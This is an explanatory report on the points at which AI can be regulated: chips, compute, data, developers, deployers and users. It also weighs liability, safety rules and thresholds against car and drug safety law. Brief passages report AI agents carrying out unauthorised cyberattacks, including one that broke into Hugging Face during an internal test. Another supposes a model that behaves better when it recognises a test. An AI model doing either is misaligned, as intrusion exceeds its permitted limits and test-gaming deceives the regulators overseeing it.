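# Where to regulate advanced AI: developers, computing power, uses and training data

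## What are the points at which AI can be regulated?

AI regulation is the body of laws and official rules that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it is recent. State lawmakers in the United States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for legislators. Some of them have little in common, though the press calls them all "AI legislation". Colorado's AI Act deals with bias in automated decisions, while California's SB 53 deals with catastrophes that the most capable models might cause.

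A government can regulate AI by acting on the companies that develop it, the computing hardware it runs on, the settings where people use it, or the data it learns from. People disagree about which of these approaches works best for which risk, and whether any of them can keep up with the technology. Two years ago, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), people knew AI mostly for looking things up and making images; current systems solve multi-step problems on their own and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Yet most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft that members of the US House of Representatives put forward in late 2026, would take effect only after 18 months, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

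### From the chip to the harm

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to rank job applicants, and the tool keeps marking down qualified women. Many companies helped produce that ranking, and a government could have regulated any of them.

The first point at which AI can be regulated is hardware. Nvidia, AMD and Google design most of the specialised chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the leading factories depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 factories that make AI chips. Governments usually regulate this stage by requiring export licences. In January 2026, Lawfare reports, the US Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of two advanced chips to China and began to decide case by case. By 11 May it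 had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A government could also require the owners of large chip clusters to report them, as a US executive order of 2023 did until its repeal in 2025. Regulators cannot tell at this stage whether a chip will be used to rank job applicants or to model the climate.

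Most developers get their chips through cloud providers, mainly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which rent out computing power (compute, for short) from large data centres. A government can impose a know-your-customer rule that requires these providers to find out who is renting very large amounts of compute. They may also have to tell the authorities when the customer is foreign. Banks follow similar rules, but Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that far fewer companies can supply compute on the scale of the most advanced AI than can open a bank account. Cloud rules also matter for restrictions on chips, because Chinese developers had been able to rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Commerce issued an interim rule against that loophole in November 2026.

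Developers can get training data from suppliers that scrape the web, suppliers that pay crowds of people for small tasks, and specialists such as Scale AI that sell examples labelled by human workers. If the hiring tool was trained on examples from an employer that had long preferred men, the bias may have come from that data. A government can require consent before anyone collects sensitive data, as Illinois does for faces and fingerprints, or give people the right to have their personal data deleted. In cases of serious misuse, the US Federal Trade Commission has also ordered companies to delete the models they trained on the data.

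The model developer uses compute and data to train a model. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the examples in the data. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, where each operation is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference. Inference also needs compute, and recent models use a good deal of it to reason before they answer. The same model does better on many tasks when it has more time to reason, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, so its abilities are not fixed when training ends.

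The largest companies usually train general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products. The developer may never have considered a specific use, such as hiring. Requirements at this stage therefore tend to address the model's overall risks through tests before release, published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. They fall mostly on frontier developers, the companies working at or near the most capable level of the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some developers keep the weights on machines they control and sell access. Others publish the weights, and anyone with the hardware can then run or alter these open-weight models. The developer cannot recall a published model, so any requirement that depends on the developer's control has to apply before publication.

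Another company often stands between the developer and the employer. It trains the general-purpose model a little further on specialised material, which is called fine-tuning, and sells the result. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the legal assistants of Harvey and Thomson Reuters as examples. The employer that uses the hiring tool is the deployer, though some authors also apply the term to the company that adapted the model. Deployment is the first stage at which anyone can see the harm in its setting. A regulator can set a limit on biased outcomes, require reports of failures, or forbid a use outright, as Illinois did in 2025 with AI therapy chatbots. Agencies that already regulate employment, medicine or finance may need no new law to do some of this.

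The last point is the user, here the recruiter who reads the ranking and decides whom to call. Rules for users matter most where the misuse is deliberate, and nearly all US states now prohibit people from making or spreading sexual deepfakes of someone without consent. Curl and Rozenshtein also count the platforms through which an AI system's output reaches the world, such as marketplaces and social networks, as a separate stage. The rejected applicant is not part of this chain. No one in the chain sees all of it: deployers know the setting but often lack technical skill, and users know their own purposes but may be unaware of flaws that others found earlier in the chain, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026).

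One company can hold several of these roles. Google holds four on Curl and Rozenshtein's list: it rents out compute through Google Cloud, supplies data from YouTube, develops models at Google DeepMind and deploys them in its Gemini app. It arguably holds a fifth, because it also designs AI chips. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that the law should apply to the role, whoever performs it. Representative Pramila Jayapal instead wants to limit which roles a company can combine. Her proposed National AI Charter Act, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, would bar a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems. That would presumably affect Amazon, which runs a cloud business and develops its own Nova models, but the framework does not define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast notes in *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

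### Trigger, duty and enforcer

To turn any of these demands into law, a legislature has to choose a trigger, a duty and an enforcer. The trigger is the measurable fact that brings a company, model or use under the rule. The duty is what the rule requires, and the enforcer is the body that can act on a breach.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would apply to an AI system that cost more than $100 million in compute to train and earned the company offering it to others at least $500 million in the previous year. Its main requirement is that the company keep the ability to shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would enforce the bill, and could order a shutdown itself and impose penalties of up to $20 million a day on a company that defied an emergency order.

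Small differences in a trigger's wording can change which incidents a law covers. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It might well not have covered the breach that prompted it, because that breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

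A law can also use one lever to determine what it covers and place its duties at another. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which models counted. The duties to write a safety plan and take reasonable care fell on the developer, not on chip makers, and the state attorney general would have enforced them. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, works the same way. It defines a frontier model by the number of operations and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Both bills use compute as an easily measured proxy for dangerous capability, which is what lawmakers care about. Toner and Fist, who reported on a series of expert workshops in 2023, thought compute useful for this purpose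 because officials can define and verify it fairly easily, but they doubted it would be enough on its own.

A know-your-customer rule places the duty on the cloud provider, although the government's real interest is in the developer who rents the machines. Governments can also take an instrument used at one point and apply it at another. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls, its main instrument for chips, to two finished models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Members of Congress from both parties wrote to ask what legal authority the department had relied on (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

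Who enforces a rule can matter as much as what it requires. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated, only the Commerce Department could try to stop a dangerous model, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, as Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Lieu and Moran would give Homeland Security a much broader power. Private citizens can also do some of the enforcing. After the facial recognition company Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the web, a lawsuit based partly on the Illinois biometric law led to a $50 million settlement.

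### Before the harm and after it

Licences, safety standards and compulsory tests apply before anyone is hurt. Liability (the duty to compensate victims) and fines for damage done apply afterwards, although a company that expects to pay compensation also has a reason to prevent harm.

The strictest form of the first kind is pre-market approval, which requires a regulator's agreement before a product goes on sale. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require it for advanced models. Jayapal's charter would go further and license the company itself, with a new approval every ten years. The United States had already moved partway in this direction without a statute. Executive Order 14409 set up a formally voluntary review of new models before release, but OpenAI held its GPT-5.6 model to a limited preview at the government's request and launched it widely only after the administration gave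 the go-ahead in July 2026. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, treats this as government approval in practice.

The SAFE AI Act would combine both approaches. Models would have to meet government standards before a company could use them, even internally, and developers would be liable when a model took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. Courts are already hearing claims under older law, including a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. California has since barred companies there from escaping responsibility by arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

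Curl and Rozenshtein see a stronger case for acting early where harm is hard to reverse or happens too fast to remedy, as in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. But acting early requires lawmakers to predict the harm, which is difficult with a technology that has so many uses, and they may forbid harmless things along with dangerous ones. If they wait, they can learn from what goes wrong, but some people will be harmed first. Someone rejected by the hiring tool would have to discover that software had ranked her, find a lawyer, and show whether the fault lay with the data, the model or the employer. Many people in her position would never find out that software was involved. If the tool had to be tested for bias before it went on sale, she would not have to do any of this, but every maker of such tools would have to pay for testing, including those whose products were fair, and would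 probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

### Who wants to regulate what

People disagree about whether to regulate the company, the model, the chips or the use. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among those who would regulate the company. They think the law should cover the few large businesses at the frontier, identified by something like their yearly spending on AI research, much as it already does in banking and insurance. Supporters of SB 1047 and similar bills would regulate the model, so that its developer bears the burden and users stay free to do as they like with it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for regulating the chips, because they come from a handful of suppliers, whereas nobody can reliably find every place where a model is in use. The AI researcher Andrew Ng is among those who would regulate the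 use, because they consider a general-purpose technology neither safe nor dangerous until someone applies it.

The first two camps disagree less than they seem to. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue mainly about what should trigger regulation and leave open what duties it should impose. They count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so a law of either type could require the same safety plan from nearly the same firms. Ng's disagreement with both camps is more fundamental, because it is about whether developers should have the duty at all.

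## What makes one lever more effective than another?

Six questions help to compare the levers:

- Can the person or company under the rule prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else?
- Can the regulator measure what it regulates?
- How much harmless activity does the rule cover?
- How easily can people escape it?
- How soon can it act?
- Does it leave power in fewer hands?

The question about cost comes from the economics of accidents, which also offers a way to choose between safety rules and lawsuits. Curl and Rozenshtein apply it to AI in their primer and discuss the other five questions.

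### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote about the "least-cost avoider", meaning whoever could avoid an accident at the lowest cost. If the law makes that party responsible, society spends as little as possible on prevention. Suppose the maker of a biased hiring tool could correct it for $100,000, while each of the 500 employers that bought it would spend $1,000 to find and correct the bias. The employers would spend $500,000 in total, so the maker should be responsible for correcting it.

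In *Liability for Accidents*, the economist Steven Shavell (2005) points out that the idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. With AI that is often untrue. Even if the maker corrects the tool, an employer can bring the bias back by telling it to favour people who have never taken a career break.

Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a chatbot that produces plausible but false medical advice. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform that spread the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these would have been least burdensome. Curl and Rozenshtein offer only a rough guide, which is to hold developers and deployers responsible when a system fails unpredictably, and the user when someone misuses it on purpose. For material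 that is harmful in any setting, such as sexual images of children, they suggest that everyone in the chain could be liable for the whole harm.

Sharing responsibility can also weaken a company's incentive to prevent harm. Imagine that a developer and a deployer will together cause $10 million of harm unless the developer spends $6 million on a fix. If the law always splits the damages equally, the developer saves only $5 million by preventing the harm, so it has no financial reason to pay for the fix. Shavell shows that a negligence rule avoids this problem. Under that rule a company pays only if it was less careful than the law requires, so a careless developer whose deployer had been careful would owe the full $10 million. But a court then has to know how careful the developer should have been, and nobody has much experience of what reasonable care means for AI.

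### When safety rules work better than lawsuits

Liability lets a company decide how careful to be, while a safety rule makes part of that decision for it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two by four factors: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to administer. Liability works well when companies understand the risk better than officials do, but badly when a company could not pay for the damage or its victims could not identify the company responsible.

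Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, uses a formula to show why the threat of lawsuits can lead a company to take too little care. If a company spends x on precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and h is the harm an accident would do, society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. But a company that fears only lawsuits will minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the probability that victims sue and y is everything the company owns. A company with $2 billion in assets, whose product could do $10 billion of harm and whose victims are as likely as not to sue, would take only as much care as if the harm were $1 billion.

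Safety rules have a different weakness. The regulator in the model cannot tell how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard for all of them, suited to the average company. Safer companies then spend too much on precautions and riskier ones too little. Shavell finds that combining rules with liability usually works best. The rule sets a minimum, and the prospect of lawsuits pushes the riskier companies above it, so the regulator can set the minimum lower than it would without liability. Liability alone is enough only if victims always sue and companies can always pay. If either is very unlikely, liability adds nothing to the rule. The model leaves out administrative costs and assumes that companies weigh costs and risks exactly, which real ones may not.

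Under Shavell's combination, a company that has met the standard can still be sued. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when an invention benefits society more than its inventor, the fear of lawsuits may discourage useful work. They think the government should sometimes set safety standards in advance and let companies that comply pay lower damages, or none. AI developers could make this argument about their own products, but its strength depends on the quality of the standard. If the standard misses a danger, it fails to protect the victims, who also lose their claim to damages.

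All four of Shavell's factors matter for a frontier developer. The developer usually knows its own model better than any official, which favours liability. But officials may know more about the threat, for instance from intelligence about groups that want biological weapons. Shavell notes that when the regulator has such information, a rule can correct for companies that underestimate the risk. A large developer could pay for most ordinary harms, but probably not for a pandemic. If a chatbot harms someone, the family knows whom to sue, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, especially if it was an open-weight model run on private machines. Supervision would also be fairly cheap because so few companies work at the frontier. Together, these factors make a strong case for safety rules to prevent catastrophes, but a much weaker case for rules on everyday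 harms that a court can trace and a developer can pay for.

Suppose a recruitment agency with 20 employees buys a hiring tool. It knows the jobs and the applicants but cannot inspect the model. It could compensate one rejected applicant but not a thousand. It will seldom have to compensate anyone, because applicants rarely discover that software rejected them, and Curl and Rozenshtein note that people with small losses often cannot justify a lawsuit even when the losses are large in total. Liability therefore gives the agency little reason to be careful. A regulator could not afford to inspect every agency and employer like it either, because there may be many thousands of them.

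One solution is to make a larger company liable for harm the smaller one causes. Shavell gives the example of a building contractor who is liable for accidents caused by its subcontractor and so has a reason to insist on safe equipment. A law could treat the vendor of the hiring tool similarly, though this would lead to more litigation. Another option is compulsory insurance, which makes companies more careful if the insurer can see what precautions they take and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, it makes them less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. A government could also bar companies that own too little to pay for the harm they might do, but this would shut out some small companies whose products do more good than harm.

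### Rules that cover too much or too little

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that rules become blunter the closer they apply to the chip and the further they apply from the harm. A limit on chip sales holds back medical research as much as weapons research. Developers are closer to the harm, but even they cannot always separate good uses from bad ones. A model that can discuss viruses in detail may help one person design a vaccine and another design a weapon. A deployer can check who its customers are and refuse the person designing a weapon.

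A blunt rule is less of a problem when context makes no difference. Sexual images of children are unacceptable in any context, so a rule can bar models from producing them. But whether a fake video of a politician is satire or fraud depends on how people share it and what viewers believe. Rules that apply close to the user can account for this, but they require someone to monitor an enormous number of uses, and that job often falls to companies with little money or reason to do it well.

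A rule can also cover the wrong things because it relies on a proxy. In a hypothetical country with 20 AI models, 5 of them dangerous, a law applies above a certain amount of training compute. The threshold covers 10 models, including 4 of the dangerous ones, so the law regulates 6 models that aren't dangerous and misses 1 that is.

- Share of dangerous models that the law covers: 4 ÷ 5 = 80 percent.
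- Share of covered models that are dangerous: 4 ÷ 10 = 40 percent.

This is much better than choosing 10 models at random, which would include 2.5 dangerous ones on average. But one dangerous model is not covered, and the developers of 6 harmless models have to comply for no benefit. If the country lowered the threshold to cover 16 models, it might include the fifth dangerous one, but the other 11 would then be harmless.

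Where to set the threshold depends on how burdensome the duty is and how much harm a missed model could do. If developers only have to fill in a form, it hardly matters that 6 of them do so needlessly. If they need pre-market approval, all 6 may have to keep useful products off the market for months. Catching 80 percent of the dangerous models is a good result only if they are about equally dangerous. The one missed could be the most dangerous, such as a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

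California's governor asked for expert advice on such questions the month he vetoed SB 1047. In the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds often imperfect but necessary. They advise lawmakers to decide what they want to achieve before choosing a threshold, and to make sure they can later change both what it measures and the number. For example, a threshold could count a model's users if the concern is how many people it affects.

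### Detection, fines and escape

A regulator also has to find out whether companies obey. It can easily check whether a developer submitted a model for review or whether a shipment of chips crossed a border. Checking whether a company's safety practices match its public promises is much harder and requires audits, investigations or employees willing to report their employer. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than none, because honest companies pay to follow it, dishonest ones ignore it, and the public believes that someone is in control.

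Even when the regulator can detect violations, the fine may be too small. In a second invented example, a safety duty costs a company $2 million, the largest possible fine is $1 million, and the regulator detects half of all violations. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it:

$1 million × 0.5 = $500,000

A company that cared only about money would ignore the duty and save an average of $1.5 million. At this rate of detection, compliance would be cheaper only if the fine exceeded $4 million.

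Curl and Rozenshtein say that certainty of punishment deters people far more than severity, and conclude that governments may do better to spend on detection than to raise fines. In this example better detection would not be enough, because even a company that was caught every time would rather pay a $1 million fine than comply with a duty that costs $2 million. The maximum fine is the same as in California's SB 53, but companies may still comply with that law. A regulator may be able to fine a company repeatedly or get a court order, and the company may lose customers when the violation becomes public.

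Companies can also escape a rule without breaking it. A developer that dislikes the rules on American cloud providers can rent compute in another country. If new companies can enter a market easily, a rule that binds only the established ones may send customers to less careful competitors. Chips are easy to count and withhold because so few companies make them, but a shortage gives developers a reason to learn to work with fewer over time. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that this may be one reason the Chinese developer DeepSeek found such efficient ways to train its models. On this view, a restriction on compute that works well at first gives developers a stronger incentive to reduce how much compute they need.

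The levers also differ in speed. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at once. Export restrictions take longer to disrupt a business. Courts may take years. A victim who needs compensation can tolerate that delay, but a ruling would come too late to counter a fake video that appears two days before an election.

### When the tests conflict

No lever does well on every test. The power to cut off a company's compute immediately gives officials a fast remedy, but they could also use it to punish companies that the governing party dislikes. Open-weight models keep power from being concentrated among a few developers, but they also make it harder to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals.

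The number of companies in the market creates a similar conflict. A regulator can watch five developers more easily than fifty, and large companies can better afford to comply. But expensive rules may drive out smaller competitors and leave the survivors with enough political influence to weaken those rules. Curl and Rozenshtein think competition can both help and harm safety. Developers may notice one another's mistakes, and a failure at one of many companies probably does less damage than a failure at a dominant one. But a developer that fears losing the race may spend less on safety.

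How a government should settle these conflicts depends on the harm. For the biased hiring tool, it can accept a slow remedy in exchange for a precise one, because the harm happens in a known place, an employment agency can measure it, and the employer cannot easily move abroad. Cutting the supply of chips would do almost nothing for the rejected applicants. A foreign group that wants to use AI to attack a power grid is probably beyond the reach of any court, so a government might reasonably accept a blunt restriction on compute if the attack needs a lot of it.

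Even a single rule's score depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. The threshold in the invented example covered 80 percent of the dangerous models under one fixed definition of "dangerous". Suppose lawmakers were worried about unfair hiring instead, and the 5 worst models for that purpose were all small and cheap to train. The same threshold, covering the same 10 models, might then miss all 5. Lawmakers therefore need to specify the harm before they can judge which lever is most effective.

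## What can car and product safety law teach?

Road safety law uses all four kinds of lever. Vehicles have to meet technical standards, as AI models might. Manufacturers have to report and repair defects. Rules on use require drivers to hold a licence and obey traffic laws. Governments also regulate an input, fuel, although mainly to protect people from exhaust fumes rather than to prevent crashes.

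Rules for cars often depend on one another. In the 1970s, emission limits led American carmakers to fit catalytic converters. Lead in petrol would have ruined the converters, so the Environmental Protection Agency required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974. Similarly, seat belts only protect people who wear them. Federal rules required belts in new cars from 1968, but no state required adults to wear them until New York passed a law in 1984.

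### Who decides that a car or a drug is safe to sell

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, an American carmaker declares for itself that a new car meets the law. This is called self-certification, and it works in five steps:

1. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes a standard, which has to be practicable and objective. Standard 208, for example, covers the protection of people inside the car. In one of its tests a car hits a fixed barrier at 30 miles an hour, while instruments in dummies measure the forces on the head and chest.
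2. The maker satisfies itself that its cars would pass and puts a label on each one to certify this. No official has to agree before the car goes on sale.
3. NHTSA buys some of the cars from dealers and tests them.
4. The agency also looks for dangers that no standard covers. It collects drivers' complaints and makers' data, and investigates when it sees a pattern. A maker that finds a safety defect itself must report it within five working days.
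5. The maker recalls the faulty cars, which means that it tells the owners and repairs the fault for free, replaces the car or refunds the price. NHTSA can order a recall if the maker refuses, and the maker can fight the order in court.

This system lets manufacturers introduce new ideas without waiting for permission, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) argues that it can support both safety and innovation as technology changes.

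In the European Union, a new type of car must be approved before it can be sold, under a system called type approval. The maker applies to the approval authority of one member state and supplies vehicles that represent the new type. A testing organisation appointed by the authority checks them against the rules. If they pass, the authority issues a certificate that is valid throughout the EU, and the maker declares with each car it sells that the car matches the approved type.

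Approval before sale is only as reliable as the test it depends on. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. The cars had been approved by European authorities and by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which, unlike NHTSA, approves vehicles before sale. The deception came out in 2015, after researchers measured the exhaust on the open road. The EU has since given the European Commission the power to test cars already on sale, order recalls and fine makers up to €30,000 per car. An AI model that behaved better whenever it recognised a test would defeat an approval system in the same way.

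Drug regulators demand more evidence than car regulators do. An American company usually tries a new drug on a small group of volunteers, then on patients, and finally in large trials where patients are randomly chosen to receive it. *How should AI be regulated?* explains that the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug only if its harms are low enough and its benefits high enough. The agency approves each drug for a particular condition. Such pre-market approval is slow and expensive. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had fallen by more than half after Congress began to require proof that they worked, though some of the drugs that never reached the market may have been useless.

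Under self-certification, a manufacturer's mistake can harm customers until somebody notices it, whereas pre-market approval makes people wait for good products that would have benefited them. Self-certification suits cars fairly well because a fault usually hurts a few people at a time, so the agency can learn from the early crashes. It would be much harder to defend for an AI model whose first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

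### Have vehicle standards saved lives?

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, about 40,000 of them in 2019. The agency estimates prevented deaths from recorded ones, using a method that NHTSA (2015) described in an earlier estimate. Its statisticians combined the national record of fatal crashes with measurements of how well each safety technology works to calculate how many people would have died in cars without any of those technologies.

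Suppose a device cuts the risk of dying in a crash by 40 percent, and 600 people who had the device died. The number who would have died without it is:

600 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 1,000

By this calculation, the device saved 400 people, but that depends on the 40 percent being right. The journalist Christopher Jensen reported that NHTSA has conceded that no database could produce exact counts.

*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), written for NHTSA, compares the costs and benefits of federal safety standards for cars. The safety equipment, and the fuel that cars burn to carry its weight, cost just over $1 trillion in 2019 dollars. The benefits came to $17.3 trillion, most of it the value that society places on longer and healthier lives. The economic benefits alone, such as avoided medical bills, lost work and damage to cars, came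 to $3.7 trillion, still well above the cost.

But manufacturers would have fitted some of this equipment anyway. Simons and colleagues attribute $10.9 trillion of the $17.3 trillion, or 63 percent, to the standards and the rest to voluntary action. This split depends on assumptions about what manufacturers would have done without a rule. NHTSA's announcement presents the whole $17.3 trillion as a benefit of its standards, and its figure of 860,000 lives probably also includes those saved by voluntarily fitted equipment.

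Drivers also deserve some of the credit. Seat belts account for 329,715 of the 613,501 lives in the agency's estimate for 1960 to 2012, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). Belts save only people who wear them, so both figures partly reflect belt laws and public campaigns. Simons and colleagues leave the cost of the campaigns out of their total. Steering columns that absorb the energy of a crash, which work without any action by the driver, saved about 80,000 people over the same period, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

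NHTSA's method also assumes that people would have driven the same way without the equipment. Peltzman challenged this in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He estimated how the death rate had varied before 1966 with factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers. He then used the result to predict deaths for the years after the first standards and compared his predictions with what happened. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the new equipment, but Peltzman found no reduction. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers who felt safer took more risks.

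Later research has mostly found a smaller offset or none. Robert Crandall and John Graham concluded in 1984 that drivers did respond to safer cars, but that the standards still saved lives overall. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared states that had passed belt laws at different times. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by much less than NHTSA had assumed, and they found no significant evidence that it made people drive less carefully. The standards very likely saved a great many lives, though perhaps not as many as the agency claims.

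### The airbag, and the move from rules to recalls

An airbag protects people who have not fastened their seat belts, which most Americans did not do in the 1960s. The US government took 28 years to require it:

- **1969:** The Department of Transportation proposed that cars should protect front-seat occupants automatically, with airbags in mind.
- **1970:** The department adopted the requirement, to take effect a few years later.
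- **1972:** A federal appeals court agreed that the government could demand technology that was not yet in general use. But it sent the rule back, because the department had not described the test dummy precisely enough for different laboratories to get the same result.
- **1974:** Congress banned a device that many makers had fitted in the meantime, which stopped a car from starting until the belts were fastened. Drivers had hated it.
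- **1976:** Transportation Secretary William Coleman put off the airbag requirement and proposed a trial with volunteer manufacturers.
- **1977:** His successor, Brock Adams, brought the requirement back for the 1982 to 1984 model years.
- **1981:** The Reagan administration cancelled it.
- **1983:** The Supreme Court ruled the cancellation unlawful, partly because NHTSA had not considered requiring airbags alone. The cancelled rule had also allowed automatic belts.
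- **1984:** Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered makers to phase in airbags or automatic belts from the 1987 model year, unless enough states passed belt laws first.
- **1991:** Congress required airbags in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later.

The industry had some reason to be cautious. Early airbags inflated with enough force to stop an unbelted adult, and NHTSA estimates that they killed more than 290 people between 1990 and 2008, many of them children. The agency also estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017. The delay therefore probably led to many more deaths than the faults did. But regulators found those faults only because they kept monitoring a device they had required.

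*From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) treats the airbag as part of a larger change at NHTSA. Until 1974 the agency mainly wrote standards, some of which required technology that carmakers had no plans to develop. By the mid-1980s it had largely stopped writing standards and was ordering recalls instead. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Mashaw and Harfst had blamed the legal environment for this shift. Manufacturers could challenge a new standard in court before it took effect, and the agency had to defend predictions about a whole industry. In a recall case it had to show only that a particular car was defective, and judges were much more willing to side with the agency.

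NHTSA returned to writing standards around 2000, often because Congress had ordered it to. By then it mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing, such as electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids. Companies had little reason to sue over such rules, but Mashaw and Harfst point out that the equipment might have spread almost as far without the rules. Legislators who turn AI developers' existing safety practices into law would also avoid conflict, but might change little. The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed this history in 2013, telling a Senate committee that empirical evidence did not support the supposed collapse in rule-making and surge in recalls.

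The value of recalls is also in doubt. In some recent years NHTSA has recalled more vehicles than Americans bought new, yet Mashaw and Harfst find no demonstrable effect on overall road safety. McDonald (2009), writing for the Cato Institute, suggests this is because vehicle faults cause far fewer crashes than drivers or road conditions do. Recalls may still matter greatly to people who own a dangerous car. But as the Center for Progressive Reform argues in *Defective*, they usually come after somebody has been hurt. They can also come very late. Honda received its first report of a faulty Takata airbag inflator in November 2001, according to Safety Research & Strategies, but NHTSA held its hearing on coordinating a national recall only in October 2015. By then the inflators had exploded in many cars and sprayed metal fragments at the people inside.

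### Liability when software is defective

Recalls do not compensate injured people, who have to rely on product liability, the law on who pays when a defective product causes harm. In the EU this liability has been strict since 1985, which means the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. The 1985 directive dealt with physical goods, and it was never clear whether it covered software.

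The EU's revised product liability directive, adopted in October 2024, treats software as a product even when customers use it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, as The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. Judges can consider an AI product's ability to keep learning after deployment when they decide whether it is defective, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). A maker that still controls its software is also liable for bad updates and for failing to supply necessary safety updates. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product may be liable.

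The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. Once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the maker to hand over evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the product was defective unless the maker shows otherwise. A court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove either. These rules could matter a great deal for AI, because the developer holds nearly all the records.

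Whether the directive helps depends on the harm and who suffers it. A teenager who developed a medically recognised psychological illness because of a defective chatbot could claim compensation. A woman rejected by a biased hiring tool could not, because the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but leaves discrimination and purely financial losses to other laws. An electricity company could not claim if an attacker used AI to disable its grid, because only individuals can claim.

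Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and most have been slow. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other states had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany's act, published on 27 October, lets courts demand evidence from third parties such as suppliers, which its draft did not, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). At least four of the 27 states had therefore met the deadline by early December, and a few more may have. Ireland still had no published draft on 4 December, although its government had said it would be on time, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

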